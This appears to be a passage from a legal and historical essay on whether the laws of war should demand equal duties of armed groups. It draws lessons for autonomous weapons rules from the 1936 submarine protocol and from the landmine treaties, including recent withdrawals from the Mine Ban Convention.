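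In Sassòli and Shany (2011), *Should the obligations of states and armed groups under international humanitarian law*, Sassòli argues that "unrealistic rules do not protect anyone". States write the rules, so they can check whether their own forces could obey a proposed rule, but nobody does this for armed groups. If a group cannot avoid breaking the law, its leaders have less reason to respect the parts they could obey and gain an excuse for rejecting all of it.

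Sassòli's best example is the internment of prisoners. One reading of customary law, meant to protect detainees, permits internment only on grounds that a law has already established, but many rebel groups have no legislature to pass such a law. A group could comply by taking no prisoners, but Sassòli expects that its fighters would then summarily execute enemies who surrender.

He would therefore scale a group's duties to how organised it is and how much territory it controls. A movement that governed a province and fought with a regular army would have nearly all the duties that apply in wars between states, while a band in hiding would have fewer. Lawyers would set the scale for whole categories of groups, so that no group could plead its own weakness. Every group would have to respect a humanitarian minimum, and deliberate attacks on civilians would remain unlawful for everyone. The government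 would keep its full duties, since a weak enemy makes them easier to fulfil.

Yuval Shany replies that the purpose of the law is to protect people, and that high compliance is only a means to that end. Lower standards would reduce the number of recorded violations without making civilians safer. They would also reward weakness, because a group that built a proper prison, bought more accurate weapons or began to test its drones would acquire new duties. Poor states could then ask for the same concession in wars against rich ones, and Shany warns of a "race to the bottom".

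He also worries about the effect on governments. Their soldiers accept restraint partly because the law applies to both sides, even when the enemy often breaks it. If the law openly demanded less of the enemy, a government might deny that the war was an armed conflict or dismiss the rules as outdated. Civilians could then lose protection from the stronger army, which often has more power to harm them. Sassòli expects the opposite. He thinks soldiers already know that insurgents will not follow the same rules, and that stating the difference honestly would take away their excuse that the enemy broke the rules first.

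Neither offers evidence on how soldiers react. But Shany's argument about incentives is strong where a duty depends on equipment that a group can choose not to buy. If only groups with test records had to run tests, commanders who wanted to avoid testing would have a reason to keep no records.

The two scholars disagree less about remedies than about principle. Shany accepts that many duties already vary with means, because the law requires "feasible" precautions and a rich army can do more than a militia. Following the legal scholar Gabriella Blum, he compares this with environmental treaties that give states "common but differentiated responsibilities". A rule that commanders must do everything feasible to learn how a drone behaves would fit this approach. A large air force would have to run hundreds of trials, while a rebel unit would perhaps have to fly the drone over parked trucks for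 a few days. A fixed duty to hold a formal review would not vary with means.

The prisoner example also works less well for weapons. A group that captures soldiers has to do something with them, but it never has to use an autonomous drone. If it cannot learn what the drone's software does, it can use a piloted drone, which will often be safer for civilians. This argument is weaker where jamming stops piloted drones from working, because the practical alternative may then be an unguided mortar shell. Still, a duty that a group can meet by not using one new weapon is much more realistic than a duty to run a court.

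In *The move to substantive equality in international humanitarian law*, Provost (2011) doubts that the parties to a civil war have equal duties. He argues that the idea comes largely from international tribunals and corresponds to the law only "within The Hague city limits". He objects to treating equality as sameness, which he compares to an older feminism that sought justice by treating women like men. In his view, armed groups are not states and need not become like them. Each side could have duties suited to its nature, and compliance by one could still encourage compliance by the other.

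Provost also wants armed groups to help make their own rules, because law based only on their enemies' practice means little to them. This addresses the problem of groups' willingness to comply better than Sassòli's scale, which lawyers would impose from outside. But a group might write itself generous exceptions. Lawyers have not settled the matter. Jacques (2025), in *Equality of belligerents between States and armed groups*, proposed a new definition of equality for civil wars.

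### The Deed of Commitment on landmines

Provost's main example is the Deed of Commitment, a pledge that bans anti-personnel mines. Since 2000, Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that works with armed groups, has invited them to sign it. The deed parallels the 1997 mine ban treaty, which only states can join. Provost reports that most of the deed's signatories were operating in countries that had not ratified the treaty.

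Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* describes how an armed group signs a deed. Staff usually talk to the group for a long time before it signs, and the group may first revise its own code of conduct. Its political and military leaders then sign in the room in Geneva's city hall where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Geneva Call countersigns, and the canton of Geneva keeps the document. Signing does not change the group's legal status, which matters to governments that regard the signatories as criminals. The group must accept the text as it stands, so it can consent to a rule but has much less say in writing it than Provost wanted.

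Geneva Call lets an armed group sign its deed only if the leaders' orders reach every level of command and Geneva Call's staff can freely enter the territory the group controls. After signing, the group agrees on a plan with dates for steps such as issuing orders and training fighters. It then reports on its progress and accepts visits. The first verification mission, in the Philippines in 2002, examined whether the Moro Islamic Liberation Front was complying. When Geneva Call confirms a violation, it first presses the group's leaders in private to correct it. It criticizes a group publicly and repudiates the deed only if the group persistently refuses to address serious violations, which Geneva Call says has never happened.

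According to Provost, more than three dozen groups had signed the landmine deed by 2011. By January 2019, according to Geneva Call's *About us*, more than 60 of the roughly 120 groups the organization had worked with had signed at least one of its deeds, which by then also covered children, sexual violence and health care.

There is some evidence that signatories acted on the landmine deed. In a 2007 progress report, Geneva Call counted 29 signatories that had cooperated with its monitoring, nearly all of the total, and 21 that had reportedly taken steps to enforce the ban, such as orders, training or punishment. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed 20,493 mines by January 2019, including all that remained in its stockpiles. This is the most solid of these results because destroying mines is hard to reverse.

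The other figures come from the groups and from an organisation that depends on their trust. They also suffer from the selection problem that Downs and colleagues found in treaties between states, since groups that expect to lay mines are unlikely to sign. The entry conditions exclude groups with poor discipline or closed territory, which may well be the ones that do the most harm. Geneva Call has never denounced a signatory, which could mean that the groups behaved well or that it preferred to keep talking to them.

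A similar deed for autonomous weapons would be harder to monitor. Visitors can count mines as a group destroys them, but a group could delete targeting software during a visit and reinstall it afterward. Monitors would have to rely more on orders, training records and drone wreckage. A pledge never to use autonomous weapons against people would be the easiest to explain to fighters, and it closely resembles the landmine pledge.

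### A worked example: a rebel unit with twelve drones

Suppose a rebel group holds some hills but no towns. One of its units has twelve commercial drones and wants to attack army supply trucks on a mountain road where jamming cuts the radio links between pilots and drones. A volunteer fits each drone with an explosive, a cheap computer and free image-recognition software trained on photographs of the trucks. Once launched, a drone searches part of the road and dives on the first match.

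The group is invented, and the table analyzes what it could do, not what any group has done. The duties come from the December 2025 draft, which is a harder test than the report that states adopted in September 2026 because it contains more duties. "Anyone" means that the draft names nobody.

| Duty | Addressed to | Could the unit keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack civilians | Anyone | Yes |
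| Do not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that nobody could use lawfully | Anyone | Yes, if it knows how the software behaves |
| Do not use a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects | Anyone | Only on a narrow mission |
| Respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, with human judgement and control | Anyone | Only on a narrow mission |
| Do not make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States | Yes, with the same difficulty of knowing |
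| Have a chain of command in which a person assesses the law | States | Yes, though perhaps without a lawyer |
| Limit the types of target, time, area and number of attacks | States | Yes |
| Prevent the software from changing its mission | States | Yes, if it does not learn in flight |
| Be able to deactivate the weapon, or have it disable itself | States | Partly |
| Keep to a set perimeter and to military objects | States | The perimeter yes, the objects less surely |
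| Review the weapon's legality, and again after major changes | States | Barely |
| Test it realistically | States | Crudely |
| Reduce bias in the data and blind trust in the computer | States | Partly |
| Provide clear displays, instructions and training | States | Yes, in a simple form |
| Prevent and investigate violations, and hold people to account | States, and in part parties to the conflict | Partly |

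This unit can easily meet limits on area and time because its drones have such short range and battery life. If a drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour and its battery lasts ten minutes, it cannot travel more than about 10 kilometres, leaving aside the wind. It therefore cannot reach a village 15 kilometres away, even if jamming disables its navigation. A long-range drone that an army buys for thousands of dollars is not limited in this way. The number of attacks is also limited, since each of the unit's drones can strike only once.

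The unit could add a timer that makes the drone land and disarms the explosive after eight minutes. That would formally meet the draft's deactivation requirement, which allows a weapon to disable itself if an operator can't switch it off. But homemade fuses can fail, and a live explosive beside the road could kill a shepherd a week later.

The software is the harder part. The unit could confine it to one type of army truck, but it would have to know whether civilians drive the same model and how often the software confuses civilian and army trucks. Unlike a small state with a sealed import, the unit can open the program, see which photographs the volunteer used, and add more. But reading the program would not explain why it identifies a particular lorry as an army truck.

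To test the software, fighters could fly an unarmed drone over traffic and compare its matches with what they saw. At 30 vehicles a day, they would need ten days to reach 300. They would probably do this in good weather and well away from the army, so the trials would show little about how the software performs at dusk, in smoke or under jamming. They might also have no army truck to test it on, in which case they would learn how often it mistook a civilian vehicle for a target but not how often it missed a real one.

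A formal legal review is even less feasible. A commander could ask whether the drone might hit a civilian vehicle and whether anybody knows how often that happens. This would be useful, but nobody independent of the commander would judge the answers, and a fighter who objected might be in danger. Investigations after a strike have the same weakness.

The unit could avoid much of this by launching only when lookouts had confirmed that civilians had left the road and that an army convoy was approaching. Mistaken matches would then be much less likely to harm a civilian, even though nobody had measured the error rate. The group would have fewer chances to attack, because many roads in civil wars carry villagers and soldiers together, and it might refuse to accept this limit. A group that is losing may care more about stopping supplies than about sparing civilians. But it would then be unwilling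 to comply rather than unable, and more equipment would not change that.

The draft requires only states to limit the area, time and targets of an attack, although the unit could keep those limits too. Drafters could apply them to every party to a conflict and leave formal reviews and full testing to states. Both sides would then have the same duties when they launch a weapon, as Shany wants. Armed groups would not need testing facilities, which would answer much of Sassòli's complaint.

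Governments may resist any wording that seems to recognise rebels. They faced the same difficulty in 1949 and solved it with a sentence in Common Article 3, which provides that applying the article does not affect the parties' legal status.

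## The submarine rules of 1936: a strict standard that war set aside

Forces with trained officers and legal advisers also abandon rules they are able to keep. In the 1930s nearly all the major naval powers accepted that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were safe. Germany abandoned the rule within seven weeks of the start of the Second World War, and the United States did so within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Writers on autonomous weapons cite the case as a warning, but they disagree about whether the rule was too demanding or only lacked enforcement.

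### A place of safety

The law of naval war already protected merchant sailors. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship and search it for contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy fight. In some circumstances it could then sink the ship, but only after seeing to the crew's safety. As Scharre and Lamberth explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a navy could destroy the supplies but had to treat the sailors as non-combatants.

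The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied this law to submarines in an article reproduced in Hansard (1935), the record of the British parliament. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to put the passengers, crew and ship's papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship kept refusing to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea and weather were calm enough and either land was near or another ship could pick people up. Giving the crew time to reach the boats was therefore not enough, as a legal expert pointed out in a Manchester Guardian article in July 1935 (Papers Past, *Treaty of London*).

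In November 1936 the treaty's signatories restated the rule in a short protocol that any state could join. Hoffman, in *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare*, counts 48 nations bound by it, and the treaty record in lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) now lists 53. Germany, which had promised in 1935 to follow the rule whatever other powers did, also joined.

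### Why the rule did not fit the weapon

A cruiser could stop a merchant ship with little risk because it had the guns and armour to win any fight that followed. A submarine was safe only while hidden. Once it surfaced to give a warning, a merchant ship could sink it by ramming or with a single small gun. By 1939 even an unarmed merchant ship could radio for warships. A submarine also could not spare sailors to take a captured ship into port, and it had no room for survivors.

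These problems were known by 1932, when an article in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute observed that a submarine alone on the open sea could not provide a place of safety. The law required a ship to submit to a search only if those aboard would be safe afterwards. The article added that a merchant captain who expected to end up in an open boat even if he submitted had good reason to flee.

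At the start of the First World War, German submarines gave warnings, searched ships and looked after the crews. In February 1915, in response to the British blockade, Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. Britain had been arming its merchant ships since 1913, and had told their captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly chasing them, even if it had not attacked. When the United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them, Germany agreed but Britain refused, arguing in part that submarines could not effectively follow the traditional rules.

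Britain tried to abolish submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others objected only to how navies had used them. In 1930 the United States also supported abolition, arguing that submarines had "revolted the conscience of the world", according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). Abolition failed again, and states settled for the old rule, although the First World War had already shown how badly it fitted submarines.

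### How each side abandoned it

The orders in this table come from Scharre and Lamberth and from the judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, which the history website PHDN reproduces.

| Date | Order or announcement |
|---|---|
| 3 September 1939 | Hitler orders German ships, including submarines, to follow the law on warning merchant ships |
| 21 September 1939 | U-boats, the German submarines, are to attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel, even a neutral one |
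| 1 October 1939 | Britain announces that it has ordered merchant ships to ram U-boats if they can |
| 17 October 1939 | U-boats are to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
| 6 January 1940 | U-boats are to attack all ships in a defined part of the North Sea |
| 18 January 1940 | U-boats may sink ships without warning near enemy coasts where Germany can blame mines, except American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships |
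| 8 May 1940 | Britain announces that all vessels in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway, are to be sunk at night |
| 7 December 1941 | The US Navy orders unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan |

Germany justified its October order by the conduct of British merchant ships, many of which carried guns or sailed in convoys with armed escorts, and which had orders to report any submarine they sighted. An instruction to U-boat crews, held in the U-boat Archive, warned that English ships were to attack every German submarine with whatever they had. Scharre and Lamberth accept that ships behaving like this had in effect become combatants. But the British instructions that Germany used to justify breaking the rule dated from 1938, before the war, when Britain was preparing for Germany to break it.

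That reason did not cover neutral ships, which U-boats also sank. At Nuremberg, the prosecution submitted an Admiralty report that U-boats sank 2,775 Allied and neutral ships during the war. The report's figure for the first year was 253, most of them sunk without warning, according to a January 1946 newspaper article in Papers Past.

Crootof (2015) finds that every state with submarines except Japan broke the rule in some form. The exception is doubtful, because the Lieber Institute includes Japanese attacks along the American Pacific coast in its account of unrestricted submarine warfare.

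In the invented figures used earlier to compare rules, a strict rule with a strictness of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.95 would provide protection of 0.76 if states fully complied. If compliance fell to 0.1, protection would be only 0.076, less than half of what the mild rule achieved. Nobody could have predicted such a fall from the number of states that joined the protocol, because joining hardly restricted a navy until it had an enemy's trade to attack.

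### The judgment on Dönitz

Karl Dönitz commanded the U-boats and later the whole German navy. At Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the surviving German leaders, the prosecution charged him with waging submarine warfare contrary to the protocol. The tribunal reached different conclusions about different ships and orders.

The tribunal would not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, since Britain had made its merchant fleet part of the navy's warning network. Germany had also declared zones in which it would sink neutral ships on sight, a practice it had used in the First World War and Britain had copied. The states that wrote the protocol knew about such zones but made no exception for them, so the tribunal ruled that sinking neutral ships there without warning was a violation.

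Dönitz had also ordered crews not to rescue survivors. His defence argued that the safety of the submarine came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. His lawyer pointed out, in a closing speech published by Harvard Law School, that Britain had forbidden its ocean-going merchant ships to help a ship that a U-boat had attacked. The tribunal replied, in the text on PHDN, "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit." It held that a commander who could not rescue the crew could not sink the ship and "should allow it to pass harmless before his periscope". The tribunal did not find it proved that Dönitz had ordered survivors killed, but it strongly censured two ambiguous orders.

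Otto Kranzbühler, who defended Dönitz, got permission to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the American Pacific fleet. He put the answers in evidence on 2 July 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The tribunal cited these answers and the British order for the Skagerrak, and said that Dönitz's sentence was "not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of submarine law. Dönitz received ten years in prison for other crimes.

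The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the law and declined only to punish him for it, though its decision is sometimes read as excusing him because the Allies had done the same. British conduct helped him in two ways. Merchant ships lost their protection under the rule when Britain armed them, and the Allies' own breaches spared him punishment for the attacks that remained unlawful.

### Too useful to restrict?

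The most common explanation for the rule's failure is that it took away the submarine's military value. Lin (2017) writes that states ignored humanitarian restrictions on submarines once they interfered with effective fighting, and thinks states could also ignore the laws of war when AI-enabled weapons are everywhere.

Crootof compares attempts to ban weapons from the crossbow to the blinding laser, and finds that most of the failures involved weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon could. Submarines fit this description well. According to the Nuremberg judgment, they did nearly all the real damage that the German navy inflicted. Crootof thinks some autonomous weapons fit it too, because they react faster than people can, and she advises states to regulate such weapons instead of trying to ban them. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also considered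 a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future, but mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

The usefulness of submarines cannot fully explain why the rules failed. Scharre and Lamberth point out that poison gas is useful too, since even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes them slower and less accurate. Yet Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, even though they bombed each other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth credit fear of retaliation and the simplicity of the rule. A ban on all gas is easy to understand, whereas a rule that lets submarines attack some ships in some circumstances invites argument about every case. They suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. But states had refused one in 1899, 1922 and 1930, and a clear rule does not help if the navies that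 want the weapon reject it.

Submarines could obey the protocol, but only by giving up their most valuable use, which was cutting off an enemy's trade across an ocean. As the tribunal said, a captain could always let the merchant ship go. Submarines could still attack warships, and they could sink merchant ships that resisted or whose crews could safely reach land. Navies were unwilling to accept this limit, and their reluctance grew with what they expected to gain from sinking merchant ships.

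### Too weakly enforced?

The other explanation is weak enforcement. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army colonel's study of autonomous weapons, concludes that the submarine treaties failed because they lacked clear definitions, transparency and effective ways to hold anyone accountable. The complaint about definitions is only partly right. The drafters described a place of safety in detail, even mentioning the weather, and the tribunal had no difficulty applying the description. But they did not define a merchant ship, and both sides exploited the uncertainty over whether a ship still counted as one if it carried a gun or reported submarines by radio.

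There is better evidence that outside pressure could restrain submarines. In August 1915, after American protests, Germany ordered its captains not to sink passenger ships without warning, and attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of the year. The order of January 1940 spared the ships of four powerful neutrals and told captains to attack where Germany could blame mines. Germany would have had no need to hide its breaches if it had cared nothing about the rule.

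This pressure worked only while Germany had more to lose than to gain by defying it. In January 1917 its leaders chose unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of breaking the stalemate, despite the risk that it would bring the United States into the war, which it did. In the Second World War, the United States went from being a neutral that could demand restraint to a belligerent with enemy merchant ships to sink. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that deeper agreements need heavier penalties fits these events well, but by 1942 no strong neutral country was left to impose a penalty.

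The protocol is still in force, and no later treaty on submarine warfare has replaced it, but it may matter little in practice. Crootof observes that general law and custom now govern most of what submarines do. An article for the Naval Submarine League, an American submariners' association, concludes that in a hypothetical war over Taiwan, American submarines could lawfully sink Chinese merchant ships under the US reading of the law, though their rules of engagement would probably not allow it. The Lieber Institute counted only three submarine torpedo attacks between 1945 and early 2025, all on warships, so no major navy has had to choose again between obeying the protocol and attacking an enemy's merchant shipping.

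### Where the comparison breaks down

Bell presents the submarine campaigns as a precedent for weapons without meaningful human control, but people controlled submarines very closely. A captain typically watched a ship through the periscope and decided to fire. The protocol dealt with what happened to the people on board the attacked ship, so its failure is not evidence that states will refuse to keep a person in charge of choosing targets, but it does show how states may treat a rule that takes away a military advantage.

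The proposals for autonomous weapons differ greatly in how much military advantage a force would give up by complying. A duty to keep a radio link until impact comes closest to the submarine rule, since it would deny Ukraine the use of its guided drones wherever Russia jams them. The ICRC's limits on area, duration and type of target are more like a rule that submarines may attack only warships, which Scharre and Lamberth mention as an option that states never tried. Such a rule would still allow an important use of the weapon. It might have failed anyway, because Germany wanted submarines mainly to attack trade. Similarly, a force that wants autonomous drones to destroy supply trucks would gain little from permission to attack tanks.

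Breaches would also be harder to detect. When a submarine sank a merchant ship without warning, survivors could often describe the attack, and the Admiralty could count the losses. Crootof and Sauer both point out that when an autonomous weapon is used, outsiders cannot tell how much a person decided. A defence lawyer in Kranzbühler's position might find no admiral able or willing to confirm what the other side had done, and a prosecutor might be unable to prove the original breach.

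The tribunal's ruling on neutral ships may be more relevant to autonomous weapons than the rule's failure is. The tribunal refused to accept that a government could remove neutral ships' protection by declaring a zone and warning them to stay out. An army could similarly announce that it will treat every vehicle on a certain road as hostile, then send drones to attack whatever moves there. The ruling does not settle that case, because the tribunal was applying a treaty about ships.

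## Landmines: a ban without the major powers and a weaker rule with them

Within a year and a half, states wrote both a mild rule and a strict one for anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them. Amended Protocol II to the Weapons Convention, dating from May 1996, restricts these mines, and most of the large military powers have joined it. The Mine Ban Convention of September 1997 forbids them, and the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. These mines are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, because nobody selects the person who sets them off.

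### How the mild rule led to the strict one

The Weapons Convention's 1980 protocol on mines required little and did not apply in civil wars. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and the Convention's parties later agreed to rewrite the protocol.

The new text requires every anti-personnel mine to give a metal detector a signal as strong as eight grams of iron would. Mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must destroy themselves within thirty days, and no more than one in ten may fail to do so. A backup must then disable the failures, so that no more than one in a thousand mines still works after 120 days. Soldiers who lay mines by hand may use ones that last for decades if they mark, fence and guard the minefield. The protocol also covers civil wars and binds every side in them. Testers can check its limits on detectability and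 failure rates on a range, whereas the United Nations text of 2026 on autonomous weapons contains no such figures.

The text disappointed the roughly forty governments that already wanted a total ban. It kept long-lasting mines legal and let states postpone the main technical requirements for nine years, which China, Pakistan and Russia chose to do. It covered only mines "primarily" designed for a person to set off, so states could argue about whether it applied to mines with two purposes. Self-destructing mines were also easier for rich armies to afford. The conference worked by consensus, so supporters of a ban could not outvote the states that opposed one.

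Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, unexpectedly asked them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Only governments that accepted the aim of a ban could take a full part in the Ottawa process, and a two-thirds majority could adopt the text at the final negotiations in Oslo. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when the others refused. States adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and 122 of them signed it that December, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the campaign and its sister coalition against cluster munitions.

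| | Amended Protocol II | Mine Ban Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | May 1996, by consensus | September 1997, outside the Weapons Convention |
| Parties | A little over 100 | 162 |
| United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea | All parties | All outside |
| Use | Legal under technical conditions | Forbidden in all circumstances |
| Production and storage | Legal | Forbidden, and members must destroy their stocks within four years |
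| Mined land | Clear it, or mark and guard it, after the fighting | Clear it within ten years |

The ban has more members than the weaker rule, but the countries with the largest armies have joined only the weaker rule. The ban may have attracted more members partly because it gives affected members a right to seek assistance and requires members that can afford it to support mine clearance and the care of survivors. Bernauer and colleagues found that this kind of assistance attracted states to environmental treaties. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Myanmar, all heavy users of mines, have joined neither the ban nor the weaker rule.

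### What changed after the ban

The destruction of stockpiles is the best evidence that the ban changed what states did. By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still hold some mines. Together, the world's states still have millions, according to the UN human rights report described in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

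Some governments would probably have scrapped old mines without the treaty, but Finland is an exception. It destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now plans to acquire a million new ones. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, criticises the plan as a danger to civilians. By Downs and colleagues' definition of depth, the treaty was deep for Finland because it led the country to give up weapons that it later wanted to replace.

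Production also shrank. Of the more than 50 states that once made anti-personnel mines, as many as 40 have stopped, all but four of them members of the treaty. ICBL-CMC still lists twelve states as producers, but it counts any former producer outside the treaty that has not promised to stop for good. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be producing or developing mines now.

Open trade in the mines also ended, but the treaty contributed less to that. ICBL-CMC dates the halt to the mid-1990s and attributes it to the campaign and the stigma the treaty created. But the United States suspended exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the campaign and national decisions must have come first. The treaty probably helped keep trade low afterwards.

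The casualty figures are much harder to interpret. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. At least 1,955 died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Total casualties were 10 per cent higher than in 2024. Earlier editions of the Monitor recorded more than 9,000 casualties in 1999 and about 3,300 in 2013, so whether the treaty appears to have succeeded depends on whether the comparison ends or begins in 2013.

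Landmine casualty totals mostly reflect wars. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria 1,602, together just over half of the world total, and neither country has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Syria's number rose because civilians were returning to mined areas after the fall of the Assad government. The totals also include victims of unexploded shells and bombs. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of 6,279 casualties, about a quarter, while improvised mines caused 2,077. The treaty also forbids improvised mines that are set off by the victim, but it cannot shut down rebel workshops as it can state factories.

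Clearing mines also protects people, but much of the money for it comes from countries that have not joined the treaty. One of them, the United States, was among the three largest donors in 2024.

Member governments have a better record on mine use than armed groups. From mid-2024 to October 2025, ICBL-CMC identified new use by four governments outside the treaty (Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea) and by one member, Ukraine. Over the same period, armed groups used mines in ten member states. Colombia alone recorded 1,007 incidents in 2024, 13 per cent more than in 2023. Since 1997, at least 70 armed groups have promised to stop using mines, most of them through Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment, but no new group did so between January 2024 and October 2025.

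Governments that expected to need mines were less likely to join, so changes within one member country are better evidence of the treaty's effect than differences between members and non-members. In 2022, ten years after Finland joined, its armed forces wrote that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability and had adapted their operations to the restrictions. They had planned for decades to use mines against an invasion, so the treaty appears to have changed how they prepared to fight as well as their stockpiles.

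### Did the ban change states that never joined?

States can vote for the yearly General Assembly resolution in favour of the treaty without accepting its ban. Singapore, which has not joined the treaty, voted for the resolution and explained that it still considered a blanket ban potentially counterproductive. Supporters often point to the vote totals. In 1997, 142 states voted in favour and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted in favour, 14 abstained and Russia voted against.

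Changes in production and exports are better evidence. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped making the mines without joining the ban. South Korean officials have said that their country makes Claymore mines, which fire fragments in one direction, only in a version that a soldier sets off, as the ban requires of its members. The United States suspended exports for 32 years.

Despite its June 2022 policy against transferring anti-personnel mines, the Biden administration sent them to Ukraine in November 2024 at Ukraine's request. At least 29 countries expressed concern, but a second delivery followed in December. American policy on producing the mines had also changed repeatedly. ICBL-CMC removed the United States from its list of producers in 2014, restored it in 2020 after the first Trump administration reversed the policy, and removed it again in 2022. The United States would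 not have changed course so often if it had fully accepted the ban as a norm.

The ban seems to have had less influence on states that expect a land war near their borders. India's army began receiving an order of 700,000 mines of a new type at the end of 2021. South Korea plans to mass-produce mines for artillery shells from 2030. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine. So the ban seems to have made exporting mines embarrassing, particularly for a country whose allies had joined, without making the mines unacceptable to armies that thought they needed them.

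The weaker rule has not clearly restrained those armies either. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Amended Protocol II, which requires mines dropped from aircraft to self-destruct. In December 2024, a Ukrainian group raising money for 10,000 mines to drop from drones wrote on social media that the mines had no self-destruct mechanism. Ukraine denies in its official reports that it makes any anti-personnel mines, and fundraisers' posts are weak evidence of how many mines troops used. But if the group's description is accurate, dropping these mines would break the weaker rule as well as the ban.

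The protocol may have had more influence on mine designers. Russia's POM-3 and some American and South Korean mines destroy themselves. But armies have their own reason to want this, since their troops may later have to cross the ground they mined. The protocol may therefore have required little that they would not have done anyway, which is the kind of shallow compliance Downs and colleagues describe.

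### Five departures and a suspension

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the ban. They argued that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later. The five departures are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

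| State | Formal notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | Left on 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | 18 July 2025 | Declared the treaty suspended, which its text does not allow |

The departures cannot have caused the rise in casualties in 2025, because the first took effect only days before the year ended.

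Recent military advice had not supported withdrawal. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces concluded that the country should stay in the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines did little against mechanised infantry, that Latvia had more efficient weapons, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers in peacetime. In December 2024 the Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that Estonia had no current need to withdraw. The ministers may have had better information by March or wanted to send Moscow a signal, but the military need was less obvious than their statement suggested.

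The treaty's exit clause also influenced the timing. A member must give six months' notice to withdraw, and if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. This stops members from dropping the ban when it matters most, but it also means a government that fears an invasion has to leave while still at peace. Finland's prime minister said that the country faced no immediate military threat and wanted to be able to prepare for changes.

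At least 22 member states, the group of African states, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC objected to the departures. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that they weakened the protection of civilians. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejected the idea that modern mines could be safe. Norway, which also borders Russia, was among the critics and has stayed in the treaty.

Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so it declared the treaty suspended until the war ended. It relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allows a state to leave or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that when it accepted the ban, it was counting on a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it.

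ICBL-CMC replies that the rule does not apply during armed conflict, citing Article 73 of the Vienna Convention. That overstates the article, which leaves the effect of hostilities on treaties to other law. ICBL-CMC's other arguments are stronger. The ban applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and expressly keeps members bound during a war. Its drafters foresaw that a member might be attacked, so an attack, even on this scale, is hardly an unforeseen change. The legal case against Ukraine is good, but no tribunal or rival member has made Ukraine stop.

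### Unrealistic, or good for a quarter of a century?

The ban was in force for almost 27 years before any member left, while Germany followed the submarine rule for less than seven weeks of war. Only five of the ban's 166 members have left. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, though neither had much use for mines. Lebanon, which for years had cited its security situation as a reason to stay out, joined in 2026.

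But most members never had to choose between the ban and their defence against a stronger army. Ukraine did, and it broke the ban. The five that left came to fear the same choice while watching Russia use mines against Ukraine with nothing to stop it. Gilligan's model of treaties assumes that what one state wants does not depend on what its neighbours do. For the mine ban, that assumption holds much better in Latin America or the Pacific than along Russia's border.

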